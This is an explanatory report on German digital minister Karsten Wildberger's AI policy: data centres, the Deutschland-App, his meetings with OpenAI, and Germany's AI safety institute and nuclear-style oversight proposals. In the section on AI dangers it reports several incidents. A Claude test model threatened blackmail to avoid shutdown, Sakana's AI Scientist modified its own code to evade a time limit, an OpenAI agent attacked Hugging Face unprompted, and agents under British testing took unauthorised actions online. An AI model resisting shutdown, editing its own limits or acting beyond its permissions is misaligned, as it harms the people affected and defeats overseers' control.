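Wildberger cannot order anyone to build this capacity. As the government told the Greens, companies decide whether to build private data centres. The state can speed up permits and influence the price of power. It can also bring in public money for AI gigafactories, but the Research Ministry is responsible for the gigafactories.

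New data centres also do not end Germany's dependence on American technology. In November 2025 Wildberger appeared at a press conference held by the US chip company Nvidia for the Industrial AI Cloud, a computing project for German industry. He told Reuters that sovereignty meant rethinking a supply chain that runs from rare earths and chip design to servers and cables. Still, dependence on chips is less risky than dependence on a cloud service, because a chip already in a German data centre keeps working if relations with its maker's government break down, whereas a supplier can cut off an online service within hours.

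### AI in the administration

Wildberger's most concrete claim about AI in government is that it reduces the work involved in complex infrastructure permits by more than 80 per cent. He told parliament this without saying how the reduction was measured or how many cases it was based on. Waiting times may not fall as much, because an application can still be held up for months by missing documents or a neighbour's court case. He also mentioned that Germany had won an international prize in Dubai for the best use of AI in public administration.

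The project most visible to citizens is the Deutschland-App, a planned AI-based way to deal with public authorities. SAP and Deutsche Telekom are developing the prototype. In April, Jarzombek (2026), Wildberger's parliamentary state secretary, replied to a question from the Green politician Moritz Heuberger about its cost and how many days of work the contractors would need. The app will run on the Deutschland-Stack, a shared set of standards, cloud infrastructure and a platform for applications that Wildberger wants the whole state to use. His plans also include start-ups and open source, according to heise online's *The new citizen app*.

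The models behind such services could come from several developers. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a joint offer for the German administration, which Wildberger called a "good signal". SAP also works with the French developer Mistral. In June 2026 France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, presented their first applications as evidence that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of authorities and companies. Having both options is consistent with Wildberger's emphasis on choice, provided an authority can replace one model with the other without rebuilding its software. He can insist on this for large federal IT projects, which need his approval.

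After his first year in office, heise online's *Missing Link* judged that he was running a "state product agency" and that political design was still missing. This fairly describes his public emphasis on apps and platforms, but it is less fair to the ministry's work on the AI Act, which was political.

### His contacts with OpenAI

Wildberger met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three times in his first six months in office, on 25 June, 25 September and 22 October 2025. The dates come from *Treffen der Bundesregierung mit außereuropäischen Tech-Unternehmen* (2026), the government's answer to another question from the Greens. In December he also met an OpenAI vice-president to talk about AI in the public sector. An annex to the answer lists eleven talks and panel discussions between Wildberger and the companies the Greens had asked about: four with OpenAI, two each with Google and Amazon,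 and one each with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

Altman also met Merz and the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, bringing his meetings with the government to five in one year. The Green politician Rebecca Lenhard accepted that talking to Altman could be useful, but wanted Wildberger to explain why it happened so often (osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*). The government described Wildberger's meetings with Altman as a "general exchange" or as talks about digital policy. It keeps no minutes of such conversations, and the ministry told the news site T-Online that it generally does not disclose what was said, so Lenhard's question remains unanswered. The government said its list of meetings might be incomplete, and the list covers only eleven companies, all from outside Europe, so it can't show whether European developers got less of Wildberger's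 time.

The campaign group LobbyControl links these meetings to data protection. At the Axel Springer Award in September 2025, Wildberger praised Altman's "incredible vision" and said Germany wanted to "give AI the training data it needs" (Duffy, 2026, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*). He added that this should respect authors and the integrity of knowledge. LobbyControl thinks his later actions show that he was mainly concerned with OpenAI's interests. It points to the position on looser data protection rules that EU governments agreed in October 2026, with German support, and says the text contains many of the large technology companies' central lobbying messages. *OpenAI-Chef Altman trifft Regierung* (Schöneberg, 2026) reports more than 100 meetings between such companies and the German government.

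This is good evidence that OpenAI had access to Wildberger and shared some of his aims, but weaker evidence that it changed his mind. He had called for lighter rules from his first month in office, before his first recorded meeting with Altman, and the Commission also proposed loosening data protection. Menhard writes of "personal connections" between the two men, but official appointments and a speech at an award ceremony do not establish that. LobbyControl's argument about independence deserves more attention. Looser rules on training data would help European developers too, but the companies with the most computing power can make the most of extra data, and those are mostly American.

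OpenAI has also lobbied for a German AI safety institute, according to its August 2026 entry in Germany's official lobbying register, the Lobbyregister (*Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, 2026). A month later, Wildberger said that Germany was setting one up. The timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the decision, since Britain has had such an institute since 2023 and many researchers with no link to OpenAI want more of them. The ministry still has good reason to publish who advised it on the institute's design, because the institute may one day have to test OpenAI's models.

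## What has he said about the dangers of AI?

Until the summer of 2026, Wildberger treated the dangers of AI mainly as a matter of trust, jobs and education. After several AI agents acted on their own that summer, he called for a global authority modelled on nuclear supervision and told companies to make their products safe before releasing them. Germany has also opened an AI safety institute, but the institute cannot give companies orders. His international proposals still give little detail, and the nuclear comparison works better for computing centres than for finished AI models.

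### Before the incidents

In July 2025 the AfD asked the government about two cases of AI behaving in ways its developers had not intended. In a test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The "AI Scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana AI had changed its own code to get around a time limit.

Wildberger's ministry sent the reply on behalf of the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025). The government had no further information about the Claude test. Asked about a moratorium on self-modifying AI, or a law against it, the government pointed to the AI Act and the Commission's supervision of general-purpose models, and said it planned no national rules for AI models. Asked about a central body to examine such systems, it referred to the coming enforcement law. The reply correctly describes who was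 responsible but gives little sign that the ministry was worried.

The reply called international cooperation essential and described the Council of Europe's AI convention, signed in September 2024, as the first binding AI standard in international law. *Der Atomsperrvertrag als Vorbild für KI-Regeln* (Erbe, 2026) reports that the signatories had still not ratified it two years later.

When Wildberger presented the KI-MIG in parliament on 20 March 2026, he described safety as "our moat" and not a brake (*zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, 2026). In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. He expected trustworthy AI to have such an advantage in health care, public administration and industry. Safety provides that advantage only if customers can recognise the safer product. A hospital can't easily test diagnostic software itself, so it needs standards or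 certificates it can rely on.

In the same speech, he said he took people's worries about AI very seriously. AI already writes code, analyses contracts and controls processes faster than people do, and it will change the labour market. But machines don't buy food or go on holiday, so he said the productivity gains have to reach people or growth will not bring prosperity. He did not say whether this should happen through wages, taxes, shorter working hours or some other means.

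He also worried that children who leave their thinking to chatbots would lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement, which no machine can replace. A federal minister can do little about this in the classroom, because the German states run the schools.

### From Claude Mythos to the OpenAI incident

The subject became more urgent earlier in 2026, when Anthropic warned that its new model Claude Mythos could find vulnerabilities in operating systems and delayed its release. The German government had no access to the model at first. On 8 June its National Security Council, which Merz chairs, decided to set up a German AI safety institute. Wildberger said the next day that the institute should bring together leading experts, test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

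In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, without anyone telling it to. Wildberger responded on 30 July by calling for Europe to become self-sufficient in AI faster. Self-sufficiency would solve only part of the problem, because a European developer can lose control of an agent too.

### The German AI safety institute

The institute, AISI Deutschland, was already working when Wildberger said on 29 September that Germany was "just building" it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a core team was operating by early August and that the government formally announced the institute on 31 August. The June decision also came before OpenAI's August entry in the lobbying register, which further weakens the link between the two.

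The digital and interior ministries set up Germany's new AI safety institute in Berlin. For now it is a "virtual" institute that draws on staff from two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security covers protection against attacks, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly. Wildberger wants the institute to move as fast as the technology, while Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt stresses that AI must remain controllable, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

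The AI Safety Institute's main task is to find out what the most capable models can do and what risks they carry for Germany. It also advises the government, builds up national expertise and works with its counterparts in Britain and France and with the EU's AI Office. *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the ministry mentioned increasingly concrete risks from loss of control when it announced the launch. This is a considerable change from the reply of July 2025.

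The government had not disclosed the institute's budget or number of posts when it opened. Bitkom has asked for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The British institute, which Wildberger named as the model, gets £66 million a year.

Funding alone will not be enough to staff the institute. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety research group at the University of Stuttgart, says that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense and trains almost nobody who could test models independently. He made the point in Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues' *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (2026), a collection of researchers' comments. Pralle and colleagues add that ordinary public-sector pay may be too low to attract such people. They suggest making the institute a state-owned limited company, like the innovation agency SPRIND,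 with a law that lets it pay more and carry unspent money into the next year.

Proposals also differ on how much the institute should cover. Bitkom (2026) wants it to concentrate on testing the most capable models and reporting regularly to the ministries and the National Security Council. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to look at privacy, ethics and AI in employment, health care and policing as well. The narrower mandate seems better for the first years, because few specialists are available and the KI-MIG already makes other authorities responsible for supervising AI in those areas.

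A harder problem is what the institute should do with a dangerous finding. Suppose a developer lets it test an unreleased model, and the testers find it can break into company networks. The Federal Network Agency, which supplies some of the institute's staff, could use this information to ask the Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues fear that developers would therefore refuse access, and suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two authorities.

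Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, has the opposite worry, that the institute could produce excellent research that changes nothing if no authority has to act on its findings. Companies could also advertise that a government had tested their model without saying what the tests found. Both objections are right, and a rule set in advance could partly address them. Developers would know which few kinds of finding the institute must pass on, and everything else would stay confidential.

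The tests themselves can also go wrong. Wählisch reports that in July 2026, agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given them internet access but had not actively monitored them. It disclosed the incident and set out to change its testing practices.

### His proposals of September 2026

On 3 September Wildberger called for international supervision of AI, modelled on nuclear supervision, in response to the latest incidents with AI agents. "The risks are real," he said, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Wildberger regt internationale Regulierung an* (2026) reported that by 26 September he was also seeking closer international cooperation on AI regulation.

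On 29 September, he told the broadcasters RTL and ntv that over the previous two months there had been more and more incidents in which AI agents did things they should not do, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen*. He said the world was not "a testing ground for products", so companies had to make them safe beforehand.

This demand is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the incident that worried him. The OpenAI agent was still in testing, so a rule that applies only before a product goes on sale could have come too late. Rules for how companies test and use their models internally would help more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to this in September when he proposed giving outside teams largely unrestricted access to the leading American companies' development, testing and monitoring. Wildberger put the responsibility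 on the companies first, but he did not say what should happen to one that releases an unsafe product anyway.

He considered cooperation with the United States and China especially important for regulation, since AI does not stop at borders. He said governments should rehearse possible emergencies together, such as cyberattacks by criminals, and could also agree not to develop certain capabilities or not to make them available. He added that Europe would be taking a risk by not taking part, and that it needed its own solutions.

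Agreements to limit access look more realistic than agreements to ban development. A model that can find a hole in a hospital's network can help an attacker get in or help the hospital close the hole, so a ban on developing the capability would also deprive defenders of it. An agreement on access could let trusted security teams use such a model while keeping it from the general public. However, it would not protect anyone from the developer's own mistakes, and a thief who copied the model could ignore it.

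Many governments made similar demands. *KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026) reports that Germany supported an international initiative for binding safety tests and independent checks of very capable models. A group of states including Austria, probably as part of the same initiative, proposed an international body that could carry out inspections, set binding standards and call emergency meetings when AI systems pass certain levels of capability (JETZT, *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit*, 2026). *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (Reich, 2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government backed a call for stricter oversight, and that critics feared a sham solution.

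### Can inspectors check AI like nuclear material?

The German word *Atomaufsicht* usually means the authorities that license and inspect nuclear power stations. An international version would suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for reactors but is better known for checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Wildberger's demand for safe products resembles licensing a reactor, while an agreement to give up certain capabilities is more like arms control and needs inspectors who can detect cheating.

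Nuclear inspectors have something physical to count. Countries declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and the IAEA checks the declarations by weighing and measuring material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples. It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb. The material is hard to produce, and the plants that produce it are large and hard to hide.

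The closest equivalent for AI is the hardware. Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could count the chips, compare the electricity bill with what the operator declares and require records of long training runs.

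Inspectors would have much more trouble with a finished model. It is a file, which an employee or a thief can copy without anything going missing, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Capability is also harder to measure than weight. Wählisch points out that, to find abilities ordinary tests would miss, testers often have to remove a model's safeguards and give it tools, so two careful teams could reach different results. Counting chips would therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs, but inspectors could not use it to check that nobody has an agent with a forbidden skill.

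The non-proliferation treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them only voluntarily. An AI authority, by contrast, would have to inspect those two countries above all, because they have the leading developers. The IAEA also cannot punish violations itself and instead reports them to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

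Researchers disagree about whether the model is worth copying. Wildberger's idea is not new, as the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger proposed a UN agency for AI modelled on the IAEA in an article described in the University of Lucerne's *TAGESSPIEGEL* (2024). Bayer (2026), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the EU to lead such an organisation, which would be easier to start but could not inspect American or Chinese developers without their consent. Experts whom Erbe cites consider the treaty's controls imperfect but a start.

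Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. The incidents of 2026 have made AI look more dangerous than it did in 2023, though none came close to the damage of a nuclear weapon. Commenting on Amodei's plan, Hagendorff supported more control but doubted that a coordinated slowdown would happen. The plan depends on the United States extending its lead over China, and an arms race conflicts with coordination. Wildberger avoids that contradiction by treating China as a partner, but he still has to explain why Beijing and Washington would let inspectors in.

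### Two other voices in the government

In a radio interview two weeks after the call for a global authority, Wildberger's parliamentary state secretary, Thomas Jarzombek, was more cautious, dampening expectations of simple solutions to the dangers of AI (rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026)). This suggests that the ministry regarded such an authority as a distant goal, though it does not contradict Wildberger, who had not promised that one would be quick or easy to create.

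Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul, also of the CDU, was more direct about the companies. At the United Nations on 26 September, he criticised their voluntary commitments and called for better testing before release and a duty to report security flaws, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). His proposals are narrower than creating a global authority and easier to put into practice, since governments can require reports without first agreeing on inspections. US President Trump had already rejected stricter regulation, which is a serious obstacle for both ministers.

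### From October to December 2026

In October hundreds of AI researchers warned in an open letter that attacks like the one on Hugging Face could happen again and do greater damage to critical infrastructure, as News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026) reported. That autumn Wildberger emphasised AI's benefits, describing it as the best defence against cyberattacks. He has a point, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but the flaws also have to be fixed. A small town or hospital may take weeks to install an update, and an attacker with a capable agent needs much less time to exploit the flaw.

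He sounded more optimistic again at the government's Digital Summit in November, where he spoke of a "Team Yes" and a "Team No". These labels may encourage companies to try new technology, but they don't clearly fit people who want to use AI and also want stricter safety rules, a position close to his own in September. Even some people who welcome the technology wanted more than a "yes", including Jutta Horstmann, who complained that the summit lacked a vision for society.

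In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI safety framework within a year (Euronews, *UN-Generalsekretär Guterres drängt auf globalen KI-Sicherheitsrahmen binnen eines Jahres*, 2026). His call gave the wider campaign a deadline, which Wildberger's proposal lacked.

An interview on 1 December covered growth and young people's entry into work, among other subjects. Young people's entry into work is a more specific concern than the general change in the labour market he had described in March. Junior lawyers and programmers learn partly by doing routine work that AI can now do. If companies stop hiring them, they save money at first but may lack experienced staff ten years later. No single company has much reason to prevent this, since the people it trains can leave for a competitor, so there is a case for the state to support training.

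### Dangers he has left aside

Wildberger does not appear to have said much in public about AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Proposals for the German institute include these risks, and its second phase may cover them. He has also largely left the subject of autonomous weapons to others. Guterres has warned of "killer robots", and in Germany they are more obviously a matter for the defence and foreign ministries than for Wildberger's.

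The most important omission for his own proposals is developers' use of AI to build better AI. Amodei named it as an area where companies might have to hold back. If AI speeds up its own development, governments will have less time to test each model, and a list of forbidden capabilities could be out of date before the United States, China and Europe agree on it.
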